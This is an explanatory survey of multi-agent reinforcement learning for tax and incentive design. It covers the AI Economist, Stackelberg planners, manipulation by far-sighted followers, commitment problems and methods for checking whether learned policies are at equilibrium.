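By earning everything in one year, the worker saves 40 coins with falling rates but would pay 40 more with rising rates. In the experiments, workers gamed the learned and Saez taxes but not the US tax, which is consistent with this arithmetic. The learned tax lost more revenue when gaming increased but still collected the most overall.

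The one-step Saez analysis cannot include this behaviour, because it has only one tax year. A planner that trains alongside the workers sees the revenue it loses to gaming and can take it into account, but only for strategies that the simulation allows. Real taxpayers might move abroad, change jobs or set up a company, which these workers cannot do.

### Two very different elasticities

Zheng and colleagues estimated the elasticity in the four-worker economy by training workers under a range of flat taxes and measuring their total income under each. A regression gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but the Saez tax produced the highest welfare when they set the elasticity in its formula to about 3.

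The choice of elasticity makes a large difference to the tax rate. If *G* is 0.25 and *a* is 1.5, the formula gives a rate of 36 per cent when the elasticity is 0.87 and 14 per cent when it is 3.

Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap to trade between workers. A higher tax rate on income between 204 and 510 coins directly affects only the most skilled worker, who then builds less and buys less wood and stone. Prices fall, and the two least skilled workers earn less, even though they never reach the bracket. The Saez formula counts the income lost by the worker in the bracket but not by the others, so it overestimates the benefit of the tax. Setting the elasticity too high lowers the rates and partly makes up for this.

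The figure of 3 is therefore a correction to the formula, and it doesn't mean that workers respond three times as strongly as the regression indicates. The regression already includes some effects of trade, since it uses everyone's total income after training. But it cannot isolate the effect of changing the rate in one bracket while leaving the rest alone, which is the change the formula describes.

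### Whether the planner and workers reach an equilibrium

The planner changes the tax before the workers have finished adapting, so the result may not be a Stackelberg equilibrium. Gerstgrasser and Parkes make this criticism, and Parkes also worked on the AI Economist.

Training the workers fully for every tax schedule would have taken a very large number of steps. If each new schedule needed another 50 million steps, a billion steps would cover only 20 schedules. Workers that started from their existing policies would need fewer steps, but the planner would still get far fewer updates. Zheng and colleagues accepted the lack of a guarantee in exchange for many more planner updates.

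Their results give some reason to think the workers end up close to a best response. In the 2020 version, the workers' and the planner's policies both became stable within 400 million samples of training with taxes. Workers also learned behaviour that takes some skill, such as specialising in gathering or building and moving income between tax years. But stable, sensible behaviour can still fall short of the best response. To check, a designer would have to freeze the tax and see whether further training improves the workers' rewards.

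It is harder to tell whether the planner has found the best tax. Zheng and colleagues ran each experiment from different random starting points, with ten runs for each open map and five for each divided one. The median distance between pairs of tax schedules was 0.15 for runs in the same setting and 0.57 for runs in different settings. If the difference is equal in all seven brackets, a distance of 0.15 is about 6 percentage points per bracket, only slightly more than the smallest change the planner can make.

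This is good evidence that training is repeatable and that the reported gains don't depend on a lucky run, but it isn't evidence of an equilibrium. In the single-worker example, a planner that follows the frozen slope reaches a tax rate of 1 from almost any starting point, and its runs would agree perfectly. All the AI Economist runs use the same curriculum, so they could also share an error that the curriculum causes.

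The match with the Saez formula is stronger evidence, because a planner that ignored the workers' response would have set different taxes. Together with the gains in the larger economy, it suggests that joint training finds good policies even though it can't guarantee the best one. Rawat is similarly cautious, calling the result "suggestive rather than decisive". He points out that the ranking of taxes depends on how the designer defines welfare and on which responses the simulation leaves out.

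### A stricter curriculum for a larger economy

Adding more kinds of followers makes the order of training matter more. *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curry, Trott and colleagues, 2022) simulates 100 consumers, 10 firms and a government. Consumers choose where to work and what to buy, firms set wages and prices, and the government taxes wages and profits. A firm that sets very high prices during exploration can stop consumers from buying anything, just as a very high tax can stop them from working.

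Their curriculum brings in one group at a time:

1. Consumers learn while prices, wages and taxes stay fixed. The cost of working rises slowly.
2. Firms begin to vary their prices and wages over a wider and wider range, but their policies are random and do not learn. Consumers practise responding to them.
3. Once the full range is open, firms start to learn alongside consumers.
4. Tax rates then vary over a widening range in the same way, while consumers and firms learn to respond.
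5. The government starts to learn last.

In the AI Economist, a strong entropy bonus kept the planner random while workers practised, so the speed at which the bonus shrank determined when the planner started to learn. Curry and colleagues don't update a group's policy until the others have practised against its full range of actions, which makes the start of learning explicit and easier to control. Each group also starts learning with a high entropy bonus so that it doesn't exploit the others too quickly.

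Without the curriculum, training collapsed much more often into an economy with almost no activity. Even with the curriculum, most runs ended with very low wages and little work or production when firms could sell only to consumers inside the economy. Results were better when firms could also export, because a firm with high prices still had some customers and could keep learning.

Training with exports led to several outcomes, with different prices, wages and taxes. The best improved welfare by almost 15 per cent over the best fixed tax rate. Others produced welfare of about 3,000, below the 3,160 achieved with the fixed rate. The close agreement between runs in the AI Economist may therefore not hold in economies where firms also make decisions. A designer who trains only once could get a poor tax and not know that the same method can find a better one.

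### Later tax planners

Rawat describes two successors by Mi and colleagues. The first, TaxAI (2024), simulates an economy with up to 10,000 households, based on US data. All seven multi-agent learning methods they tested led to higher welfare than two older approaches, a genetic algorithm and a dynamic programming planner. The households again learned to avoid tax.

In 2025, Mi and colleagues introduced a method closer to a Stackelberg game. It holds the government's policy fixed while households learn until they are near their best response, then holds the households' policies fixed while the government learns, and repeats. Each household responds to the overall distribution of what households have and do, so the method doesn't have to calculate how every household affects every other. They could therefore train with 1,000 households, compared with 100 in earlier multi-agent tests in the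 same economy.

Taking turns deals with the criticism that followers never have time to adapt. But the planner could still make the frozen-slope mistake during its own turn. It avoids this only if the households' fixed policies take the tax as an input, so their behaviour changes when the tax does.

In simulation, the method raised income per person to about four times the level under the Saez tax and 19 times the level under the 2022 US federal tax. These gains are far larger than the AI Economist's, but they measure something different. Comparing income per person puts the Saez tax at a disadvantage, because its formula maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities and will accept lower total income to help poorer people.

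## Allow for followers who foresee or exploit the planner's learning

A worker who knows that this year's hours determine next year's tax rate may work less now than it would like, so that the planner sets a lower one later. This goes further than tax gaming, where workers take the tax schedule as given and move income between years. Economists call a follower *myopic* if it considers only its reward in the current round. Most of the methods so far assume myopic followers.

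### A worker who hides what an hour is worth

Suppose the worker earns *a* for each unit of hours worked, and the planner, who doesn't know *a*, takes *t* of it. The worker's best response is to work *a* − *t* units, and the tax that raises the most revenue is *a*/2. The true *a* is 1, so the best tax is 0.5, as before.

The planner tries a tax of 0.2 for one round, infers *a* from the hours it sees, and then permanently sets the tax to half the inferred value. This is an *explore-then-commit* policy. A short-sighted worker works 0.8 hours, the planner correctly infers that *a* is 1, and the tax becomes 0.5. The worker then earns 0.125 a round.

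A far-sighted worker can put in 0.4 hours during the trial. This lowers its payoff by 0.08, but the planner infers that *a* is 0.6 and sets the tax at 0.3. The worker then works 0.7 hours and earns 0.245 a round, so it recovers the loss from pretending in a single round. The planner collects 0.21 a round instead of a possible 0.25.

The planner's regret is its total shortfall from the *Stackelberg value*, the reward it would earn per round at the Stackelberg equilibrium. Here regret increases by 0.04 every round, so it grows linearly with the number of rounds *T*. If regret grew like √*T*, the average shortfall per round would shrink toward zero.

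*Learning Against a Strategic Agent in Principal-Agent Games* (Velicheti, Bose and Başar, 2026) studies this contrast in a game where the follower has private information. It proved that explore-then-commit has regret of order √*T* against a short-sighted follower, according to *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026). But a far-sighted follower may find it worthwhile to force linear regret on the planner.

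The planner doesn't solve the problem by continuing to learn. The worker can behave forever as if *a* were 2/3, which leads the planner to set a tax of 1/3. The worker then puts in 1/3 of an hour and earns 0.167 a round, still more than the 0.125 it gets by being honest. The planner collects only 0.111 and can't tell from what it observes whether the worker's *a* really is 2/3.

### What a limit on manipulation restores

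Güçlü and colleagues derive a general lower bound from this kind of imitation. In their game, the planner estimates a number that only the follower knows and uses the estimate to set incentives. The follower prefers the estimate to be wrong in a particular direction and can shift it by departing from its short-sighted best response. Doing so reduces its immediate payoff by an amount proportional to the square of the departure.

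They give the follower a budget *C*, which limits the expected total of these squared departures over *T* rounds, up to a constant. The lowest worst-case regret the planner can achieve is then of order

max(log *T*, min(*C*, *T*)).

With no manipulation, regret grows like log *T*, because the planner still has to learn from noisy observations. Regret grows like √*T* if the budget does, and is linear again if the budget grows in proportion to *T*. The planner's average shortfall therefore approaches zero only if the budget grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

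The proof compares two followers with slightly different private numbers. If the planner could tell them apart accurately, one would gain by copying the other, and the planner would then see identical behaviour from both. The follower doesn't have to be perfectly rational for this to happen.

The planner can achieve the best possible rate simply by correcting each past observation for the known effect of its own estimate and averaging the results. It doesn't need to know the follower's budget. But the budget is an assumption about the follower, and the planner can't impose it in this model.

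A little manipulation by the follower can help a planner with a poor learning rule. In one example, the rule gives an average estimate of 0.46 when the true value is 1, and the follower wants the estimate to be 3. A small manipulation budget moves the average to about 0.48 and lowers the planner's regret from 0.1461 to 0.1457 per round. A larger budget raises regret to 0.1546. The benefit is tiny, and the planner could do better by correcting its rule.

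### Respond slowly enough that manipulation doesn't pay

A planner can weaken the motive for manipulation by waiting before it acts on what it sees. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, assume that the follower discounts future rewards by a factor δ per round, perhaps because it may leave the game. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the planner delays its reaction by *D* rounds, the follower can gain at most δ^*D*/(1 − δ) from misleading it. The follower therefore won't sacrifice more than this in the current round. To keep the sacrifice below ε, the planner needs a delay of

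*D* = log(1/((1 − δ)ε))/(1 − δ),

rounded up.

In the tax example, suppose the worker has a discount factor of 0.9 and chooses the most profitable number of hours during the one-round trial. The planner keeps the tax at 0.2 until the delay ends.

| Rounds before the new tax starts | Hours during the trial | New tax | Revenue per round afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.202 |
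| 30 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.246 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.250 |

The general formula gives 70 rounds for ε = 0.01, so it is somewhat cautious here. With a discount factor of 0.99, it gives 922 rounds. If each round is a tax year and people discount by 5 per cent a year, the delay is 153 years. The method is much better suited to a platform that updates its prices every hour than to a government.

Waiting also costs the planner revenue while the old policy stays in force. A planner can fill the time by running *D* copies of its learning algorithm in rotation, but this can multiply regret by *D*. Haghtalab and colleagues do better by choosing a batch of policies in advance and learning from the results together. For a seller that doesn't know the demand for its product, regret is then of order √*T* + 1/(1 − δ), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the follower's patience adds to regret instead of multiplying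 it.

Even with a long delay, the follower's choice may be slightly worse than its best response, which matters when two options are almost equally good for it. The Clinch algorithm allows for this in security games, in which a defender divides its guards among *n* targets and an attacker picks one. For example, if the attacker chooses an airport under some division of guards, the best division must protect the airport at least that much, less a small allowance for error. Each attack therefore rules out many divisions. Clinch needs a number of trials roughly proportional to *n*, compared with *n*³ for the best earlier method.

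Large populations also reduce the problem, because a single worker hardly affects a shared tax rate. Suppose the planner sets one tax from the average hours of 1,000 workers. A worker who expects to benefit for 100 rounds, and values later rounds as much as earlier ones, does best to cut its trial hours by only 0.025. Workers who coordinate, like the ride-hailing drivers, can still mislead the planner.

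### Private information and unknown preferences

Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, allow the follower to hide much more. In each round the follower has a new, randomly drawn private type, and the planner sees neither this type nor the follower's action. The planner also starts without knowing either side's reward function. It sees only its own reward and the type the follower reports, and the follower may lie.

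Their algorithm again delays its reactions, so that a follower who discounts the future behaves almost as if it were short-sighted. The algorithm then learns the follower's preferences from the reports. Doubling all of a follower's rewards wouldn't change its choices, so the planner needs only the relative sizes of the rewards, which it can represent as angles. It narrows down each angle by repeatedly dividing the range of possible values and using the reports to judge which part most likely contains the angle.

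The planner chooses a mechanism using optimistic estimates of its own uncertain rewards, which encourages exploration. It also leaves a margin in the follower's incentives in case its estimates are slightly wrong. Wu and colleagues prove regret of order √*T*, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with the best the planner could do against a short-sighted follower. The guarantee depends on the follower discounting the future and on its types coming from a fixed distribution.

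*A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies several followers whose actions affect one another. The planner knows the general form of their costs but not the coefficients. It alternates between random incentives that reveal the coefficients and the incentives that look best under its current estimates. The share of random rounds shrinks over time, roughly in proportion to log(*T*)/√*T*.

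Their regret bound is of order √*T* log *T*, but the regret sums squared gaps in social cost. If the squares sum to about √*T*, the gaps themselves could sum to as much as *T*^(3/4), so the bound is weaker than it looks next to the others. The framework also assumes followers play the unique Nash equilibrium under the current incentives in every round. A follower that acted as if it had different costs would corrupt the estimates.

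| Source | How the follower behaves | Planner's regret, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Velicheti and colleagues | Short-sighted | √*T* |
| Velicheti and colleagues | Far-sighted, with no limit on manipulation | Can reach *T* |
| Güçlü and colleagues | Far-sighted, with manipulation budget *C* | max(log *T*, min(*C*, *T*)) |
| Haghtalab and colleagues, pricing | Discounts the future | √*T* + 1/(1 − δ), with log factors |
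| Wu and colleagues | Discounts the future and may lie about its type | √*T*, with log factors |
| Vasileiou and colleagues | Plays the current equilibrium | √*T* log *T*, in squared gaps |

A follower that is still exploring can mislead the planner unintentionally. *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (2024) gives a game in which both sides explore and then commit. If the planner stops exploring first, it bases its choice on the follower's exploratory actions, and both can end up with linear regret. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2025) designs planners for followers that are also learning, with regret bounds of order √*T* or *T*^(2/3) depending on the setting.

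### When the planner exploits the followers' learning

A planner that knows how its followers learn can exploit this. Suppose the original worker doesn't see the current tax before choosing its hours. Instead, it chooses the hours that would have earned it the most over all past rounds, which equal 1 minus the average past tax.

The planner charges no tax for the first 37 per cent of the rounds, and the worker learns to put in a full hour. The planner then raises the tax to 1. The average tax rises slowly, so the worker cuts its hours gradually and still works about 0.37 hours at the end.

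| | Planner's average reward | Worker's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Constant tax of 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| No tax, then a tax of 1 | 0.37 | 0.07 |

The planner gets almost 50% more than its Stackelberg value, while the worker ends up with about half of what a constant tax would have left it. Yet the worker has learned well by the usual standard of regret. It has almost none, because no constant number of hours would have earned it noticeably more over the whole period.

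Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, work out when this is possible in games with finitely many actions. A *no-regret* learner is one whose average regret, compared with the best single action in hindsight, shrinks to zero. They call a learner *mean-based* if it nearly always picks an action whose total past payoff is close to the best. Several popular algorithms, including multiplicative weights, have both properties.

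In their example, the follower has three actions. Each cell below gives the planner's reward and then the follower's, with 0.1 in place of a number they let shrink toward zero.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Middle | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Planner plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner wants to play Bottom against Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the follower prefers Middle, and the planner loses 2. At exactly half, the follower is willing to play Right and the planner averages 0. No other policy does better, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

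Now suppose the planner plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for 500, and the follower always picks the action with the highest past total.

| Rounds | Planner | Follower | Planner's total | Follower's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 |

Middle is the best reply to Bottom, but it lost 500 in the first half and makes up that loss only by the end of the second half. The planner averages 0.9 a round over all 1,000 rounds. The follower's total is 0, the most any single action would have earned, so it has no regret.

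The follower would have regret under a stricter test called *swap regret*, which measures how much more it would have earned by switching to another action in every round where it played a particular one. Here the follower played Right 450 times, always against Bottom, and would have earned 450 more by playing Middle in those rounds.

Deng and colleagues prove that a planner can't beat its Stackelberg value by more than a vanishing amount per round if the follower's average swap regret shrinks to zero. Each action such a follower plays is almost a best response to the planner's average behaviour over the rounds in which the follower plays it. The same limit applies to any no-regret learner in a constant-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and to any no-regret learner with only two actions, since with two actions no regret implies no swap regret.

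*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that followers need this stricter property, low swap regret, to be protected in every game. For any learning algorithm without it, there is some game in which a planner can gain an amount proportional to *T*. That game may have a very large number of planner actions, so the result doesn't mean that every ordinary learner is easy to exploit.

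A planner can get close to its Stackelberg value against any single no-regret learner, provided none of the follower's actions is redundant. It does this by playing its Stackelberg policy, shifted slightly so that the follower strictly prefers the intended response. This can fail with several no-regret followers, because they need not settle on a Nash equilibrium. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two followers in which the planner earns less than its Stackelberg value. The planner can still secure a value based on correlated equilibrium, a looser notion that lets followers' actions depend on one another.

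### Contracts and persuasion

The tax that starts at zero and jumps to 1 resembles a *free-fall* contract, in which an employer offers generous pay for a while and then pays nothing. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (2024) finds that such contracts are the best way to exploit a mean-based worker when pay is a fixed share of output. With more general contracts, free-fall contracts are not always best. In one example with four actions, the best free-fall contract earns the employer at most 0.753 a round, while another changing contract earns at least 0.764.

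*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) extends the theory to a class of problems that includes contracts and *Bayesian persuasion*. In persuasion, the planner knows something the follower doesn't, such as the quality of a product it is selling, and chooses what to reveal. The planner can again beat its Stackelberg value against some mean-based followers, but not against followers with no swap regret.

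They also calculate how far the planner's average reward can be from the Stackelberg value *V*. If the follower's average swap regret is *r*, the planner can guarantee about *V* − √*r* and can't get more than about *V* + *r*, ignoring constants. When *r* is 0.01, the planner's average reward can be about 0.1 below *V* but only about 0.01 above it. The shortfall can be larger than the gain because a follower with this much regret may choose an action that is 0.1 worse for itself one time in ten, and each such choice might reduce the planner's reward by 1.

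The upper limit doesn't hold if the follower has private information, such as how much a bidder values the item in an auction. A seller can sometimes exploit such a bidder even if the bidder has no swap regret.

### Why a good tax may not be believable

Exploitation depends on followers who look backwards, but followers who look ahead may create the opposite problem by refusing to believe a policy that would benefit everyone.

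Suppose the worker chooses its hours before the planner collects the tax. The planner announces a rate of 0.5, and the worker works 0.5 hours. The planner could then raise the rate to 1 and collect 0.5 instead of 0.25, leaving the worker with no income after tax and a payoff of −0.125. A worker who expects this chooses *h* = 0, and both end up with nothing.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, call a policy *consistent* if it is the best choice at each point in time, given what people have already done and that later choices will follow the same principle. In the tax example, a rate of 1 is consistent and a rate of 0.5 isn't. The optimal plan is *time-inconsistent*, meaning the planner will want to abandon it later.

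In Kydland and Prescott's two-period version, the consistent policy leaves out the effect of the second period's policy on what people do in the first. This is the response term again, but the response now comes before the policy. The policy leaves out this effect because the policymaker can't influence decisions that people have already made. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness isn't the cause, since their policymaker considers the whole future.

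The planner doesn't have to be greedy either. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2004) describes a government that wants only to help its citizens and must pay for a fixed amount of public spending. It can tax savings, which people choose in advance, or work, which they choose later.

Suppose people's hours equal the share of their pay that they keep, and they save 0.2 times the share of their savings that they expect to keep. The government needs to raise 0.24 in tax. If it can commit to tax rates in advance, it taxes both pay and savings at 28 per cent. If it can't, it takes all the savings once they exist, since taxing them can no longer discourage anyone from saving. People foresee this and save nothing, so the government has to tax pay at 40 per cent. If effort and saving have quadratic costs like the worker's,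 people's total reward is 0.31 with commitment and 0.18 without it.

Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, everyone else would benefit if the government revoked the patent, but inventors who expected that would invest less. An online platform that promises to wait before copying sellers' products has the same incentive to break its promise.

Kydland and Prescott also considered governments that re-estimate their models after each policy change and then choose the best policy for the new estimates. In most of their examples, this process converged to a consistent policy that was worse than the optimum. In others, it never converged and made the economy less stable. The same two outcomes occur when a planner retrains on its followers' latest behaviour.

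### What commitment means for a planner that keeps learning

A planner can commit to a procedure for changing the tax rate rather than to a fixed rate. In Haghtalab and colleagues' model, the planner chooses a learning algorithm before play begins, and the follower knows the algorithm. The planner must also apply each new rate only to work that people haven't done yet.

Announcing each rate in advance removes the planner's incentive to raise it afterwards. But a far-sighted worker can still hide what an hour is worth, because the worker's behaviour affects later rates. To prevent this, the planner also needs a delay or some other limit on what a worker can gain by hiding it.

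Timing also matters in training. If a simulated planner can change the tax after workers have fixed their hours, and the episode then ends, it will learn to set the rate to 1. The AI Economist avoids this by setting rates at the start of each tax year and showing them to workers immediately.

Without a binding commitment, a planner may keep its word to protect its reputation. Suppose workers trust an announced rate of 0.5 but stop working forever if the planner breaks its promise. Breaking the promise earns the planner 0.5 once, while keeping it earns 0.25 every round, so the planner keeps its promise if its discount factor is at least 0.5. If workers stop working for only two rounds, the discount factor has to be at least 0.62. If they stop for only one, the planner always gains more by breaking its promise.

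Reputation works badly when followers can't check what the planner did. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, compares a central bank that fixes its exchange rate, which everyone can see, with one that promises a certain growth in the money supply. The public can judge the second promise only from inflation, which also moves for other reasons, so people will sometimes lose trust in a bank that kept its word. A bank that can't bind itself may therefore prefer to fix the exchange rate, even if inflation then fluctuates somewhat more.

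By the same reasoning, a planner that relies on trust may do better with a simple tax schedule than with a neural network that scores slightly higher in simulation but nobody can check. Random exploration is also a problem, because workers can't tell an experiment from a broken promise unless the planner announces the experiment beforehand.

### Fixed rules or continued adaptation

Followers have no reason to try to manipulate a fixed rule, since nothing they do will change it. A fixed rule is also easier to trust, and it limits the harm that a bad planner can do. Stokey argues that many of the largest policy mistakes come from incompetence or pressure from special interests, and that rules which are hard to change offer some protection. In her model, a simple rule is better than discretion if short-sighted governments are likely enough to take office.

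But a planner that commits to a fixed rule can't correct mistakes or adapt to new conditions. If it fixed the tax at 0.3 because a worker misled it, the loss is permanent. Or suppose it correctly fixes the tax at 0.5 when an hour is worth 1, and the value of an hour later falls to 0.6. It then collects 0.05 a round, while a planner that adapted to an honest worker would collect 0.09. Similarly, the Academy warns that a simple rule for monetary policy can be worse than discretion if it prevents the central bank from responding to unexpected events.

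The choice therefore depends on whether manipulation or outdated rules would do more harm. A fixed rule is likely to be better when there is one powerful follower and the environment is stable, provided the planner has reliable information from another source when it sets the rule. The planner has much more to gain from continuing to adapt when it faces thousands of small followers and changing conditions.

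Some arrangements give the planner part of both advantages. Kydland and Prescott proposed a delay between deciding on a policy and putting it into force, so that a government can't change the terms after people have acted. Haghtalab and colleagues use delays for the opposite reason, to stop followers from misleading the planner. One published waiting period could serve both purposes if it were as long as the longer of the two delays.

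Another arrangement is to give the decision to someone with a different objective. Several countries made their central banks independent from the early 1990s, partly because of research showing that a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does can achieve better results. The Academy reports evidence that such reforms can lower inflation without raising average unemployment. In the tax example, the designer could subtract a penalty from the planner's reward for each unit by which it raises the tax rate above the one it announced. The planner gains *h* per unit from breaking its promise, and *h* is at most 1, so a penalty slightly above 1 per unit is enough to deter it. Workers must also believe that the designer won't remove the penalty once they have worked.

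A planner can also commit to a rule that depends on events, such as lower taxes in a recession. This lets it respond to changes it foresaw, but followers must be able to verify that the event happened. If only the planner can tell whether there is a recession, it can deny one whenever it wants to collect more tax.

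## Test the finished policy on freshly trained followers and on people

The rewards recorded during training don't show by themselves whether the followers have finished adapting, or whether another policy would have served the planner better. To find out, the designer has to freeze one level, retrain the other and measure how much its reward increases.

### Follower regret and planner regret

The planner that judged each tax rate eight steps after introducing it settled at a rate of 0.637. At that rate, the worker puts in 0.363 hours and the planner collects 0.231, while the best rate would bring in 0.25.

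*Follower regret* is the most a follower could gain by changing its behaviour while the planner's policy stays fixed:

max *F*(θ, *g*′) − *F*(θ, *g*), over all behaviours *g*′.

*Planner regret* is the most the planner could gain by changing its policy, once followers have best-responded to the change:

max *J*(θ′, *g*\*(θ′)) − *J*(θ, *g*\*(θ)), over all policies θ′.

At a rate of 0.64, the worker is playing its best response, so follower regret is zero. Planner regret is 0.25 − 0.231 = 0.019. Both regrets are zero at a Stackelberg equilibrium.

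*A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* defines the two regrets in the same way, except that it compares only policies the learners can represent. It has the follower respond again to each alternative the planner tries. A designer who instead keeps the worker's hours fixed gets the opposite ranking.

| Outcome | Follower regret | Planner's apparent gain with hours frozen | Planner regret |
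|---|---|---|---|
| Rate 0.5, 0.5 hours (Stackelberg) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Rate 0.64, 0.36 hours | 0 | 0.132 | 0.019 |
| Rate 1, no work (Nash) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

With hours frozen, the best policy looks the worst, and the policy that brings in nothing passes.

### Retrain the followers first

The designer measures follower regret first, because the planner's score means little until the followers have adapted. To do this, the designer freezes the planner's policy, trains the followers further from their current policies, and records how much more they earn.

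The designer should then measure the planner's reward again, even if the followers gained very little, because a follower's small deviation from its best response barely affects its own reward but can change the planner's a lot. Suppose the tax rate is 0.5 and the worker still works 0.6 hours. The worker's regret is only 0.005, but the planner is collecting 0.30 and will collect 0.25 once the worker adapts.

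Further training can also leave followers stuck, like the workers that gave up building houses early on. So the designer should train new followers from scratch under the frozen policy. If the new followers earn more than the old ones, the old ones were not best-responding. If they earn less, the new training failed, and the designer may need to phase in the penalty for labour, as in the AI Economist.

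Curry and colleagues ran the first kind of test on their economy of consumers, firms and a government. After training all three groups together, they retrained one group at a time, keeping the other two fixed.

| Group retrained | Largest gain in 10 runs | Gain apart from a few anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | under 3% | under 0.2% |
| Firms | under 10% | under 5% |
| Government | under 1% | under 0.1% |

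The percentages are shares of the improvement each group had made during training. Retraining halfway through gave much larger gains, so the groups had moved closer to equilibrium by the end.

These figures are lower bounds on regret, since reinforcement learning may miss a better response. They also describe groups rather than individuals, because all ten firms share one network and retraining changes them together. A single firm that undercut the others might gain more. Consumers sometimes earned less after retraining because they competed for the same limited goods.

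The government's figure does not measure planner regret either, because consumers and firms could react to a new tax only in ways they had already learned. In some runs the learned taxes gave about 5 per cent less welfare than the best fixed rate, which suggests planner regret of around that size, unless consumers and firms had settled into a worse equilibrium.

### Then change the planner's policy

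Computing planner regret exactly would require trying every policy, so in practice the designer changes the policy slightly in several directions, retrains the followers fully each time, and records the largest gain.

At a tax rate of 0.64, a cut of 0.05 raises revenue from 0.231 to 0.242 once the worker has adapted. But if the designer waits only eight steps, as the planner did in training, revenue is 0.230 and the cut appears to lower it slightly. The test has to use a longer wait than training did, or it will repeat the same error. One way to choose the wait is to double it until the result stops changing.

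Testing small changes can also miss a large improvement. In the earlier example, the robots would not change goals below a minimum payment, so paying slightly more gained the planner nothing. The designer should therefore also test a few very different policies, such as a flat tax or the best hand-designed rule. If a simple rule beats the learned policy, planner regret is positive.

### Repeat the training, and try a case with a known answer

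One run can't show that followers have several equilibria. In Curry and colleagues' economy without exports, one run ended with much higher welfare, employment and consumption than the rest. The worse outcomes still passed the best-response test, because no group could do better by changing its behavior alone.

Curry and colleagues repeated most experiments with three random seeds, which is too few to find rare outcomes reliably. If one run in ten reaches a much better equilibrium, there is a 73 per cent chance that none of the three will reach it. A designer would need 29 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

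An error in the training method can affect every seed equally, but testing the method on a problem with a known answer can expose it. The single-worker economy is useful here because the size of the error points to its cause. A planner that measures a share *q* of the worker's response settles at a rate of *t* = 1/(1 + *q*), so a designer can calculate *q* as 1/*t* − 1. A rate of 0.64 means that the planner measured 56 per cent of the response, and a rate of 1 means that it measured none.

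The AI Economist passed a harder version of this test when it matched the Saez tax in an economy without trade.

### Why a flat reward curve is not enough

Researchers often stop training when rewards level off. A flat curve shows only that further learning of the same kind no longer changes the reward. In the tax example, both rewards are flat at a tax rate of 0.64, but also at a tax rate of 1, where both are zero. A curve can also flatten because the designer has reduced the learning rate or because the learners have stopped exploring.

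*From Individual Learning to Market Equilibrium* (2025) describes a hiring model in which a firm trained by standard reinforcement learning converged, but to a markedly different policy that earned excess profits. Standard training treats the environment as fixed, while in this model firms collectively shape the labour market they hire from.

A follower can also settle far from its best response. Kusaka and colleagues tested their planner with two deliberately imperfect followers. One did too little planning and deviated from its best response only briefly. The other reacted too weakly throughout, and its distance from its best response stayed between 0.15 and 0.66, on a scale where 0 means identical behaviour and 1 means no overlap. With such a follower, the planner's reward could hold steady and give the false impression that the follower had adapted.

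The same symptom can have different causes, and the designer often needs a further test to separate them.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Followers do almost nothing | The policy makes effort worthless, or followers gave up early in training | Train new followers under the same policy, with effort cheap at first. If they stop once it reaches full cost, the policy is to blame |
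| Planner's reward drifts after its policy is frozen | Followers are still adapting, or are moving between equally good choices | See whether the followers' own rewards rise |
| Planner's reward is flat but lower than under a simple rule | Planner judged policies too early, or reached a local optimum | Try small changes with a much longer wait. If only large changes help, it is a local optimum |
| Planner's policy goes round in a cycle | Planner overreacts, or followers are nearly indifferent | Make the planner's steps smaller. If followers still jump between the same choices, they are nearly indifferent |
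| Different seeds give different results | Followers have several equilibria, or the planner has several local optima | Freeze one policy and train followers under it from many seeds |
| Planner's reward collapses with new followers | Planner exploited the old followers' mistakes, or the new ones are badly trained | Compare how much each set earns under the same policy |

### A tax trial with people

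A policy can pass all of these checks and still fail with a different kind of follower. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues tested one of their learned taxes on people in the United States recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Groups of four played a version of the gathering and building game under four systems in random order: no tax, the US federal schedule, the Saez tax and the learned tax. Each game lasted five minutes and had ten tax periods. Participants earned an average of $11.26 for about half an hour, including a bonus that rose with their utility in the game.

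The game differed from the simulation. The researchers removed trade because they couldn't design an interface that people found usable. Walking and gathering required no labour, while building required 50 per cent more than in the simulation. People also earned less than the simulated workers, so the researchers divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three. They used a single fixed tax schedule from the simulations and did not retrain it.

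| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Games played | 57 | 68 |
| Games analysed | 51 | 60 |
| Main outcome | Equality times productivity | Welfare, with more weight on poorer players |
| Result for the learned tax | Similar to Saez and the US schedule, significantly better than no tax | Significantly better than all three alternatives |

The result is encouraging because the schedule came from a simulation in which workers could trade, while the human participants couldn't. The 16 per cent gain over the Saez tax in equality times productivity did not recur with human participants, but even in simulation the fixed schedule had been only competitive with the Saez tax.

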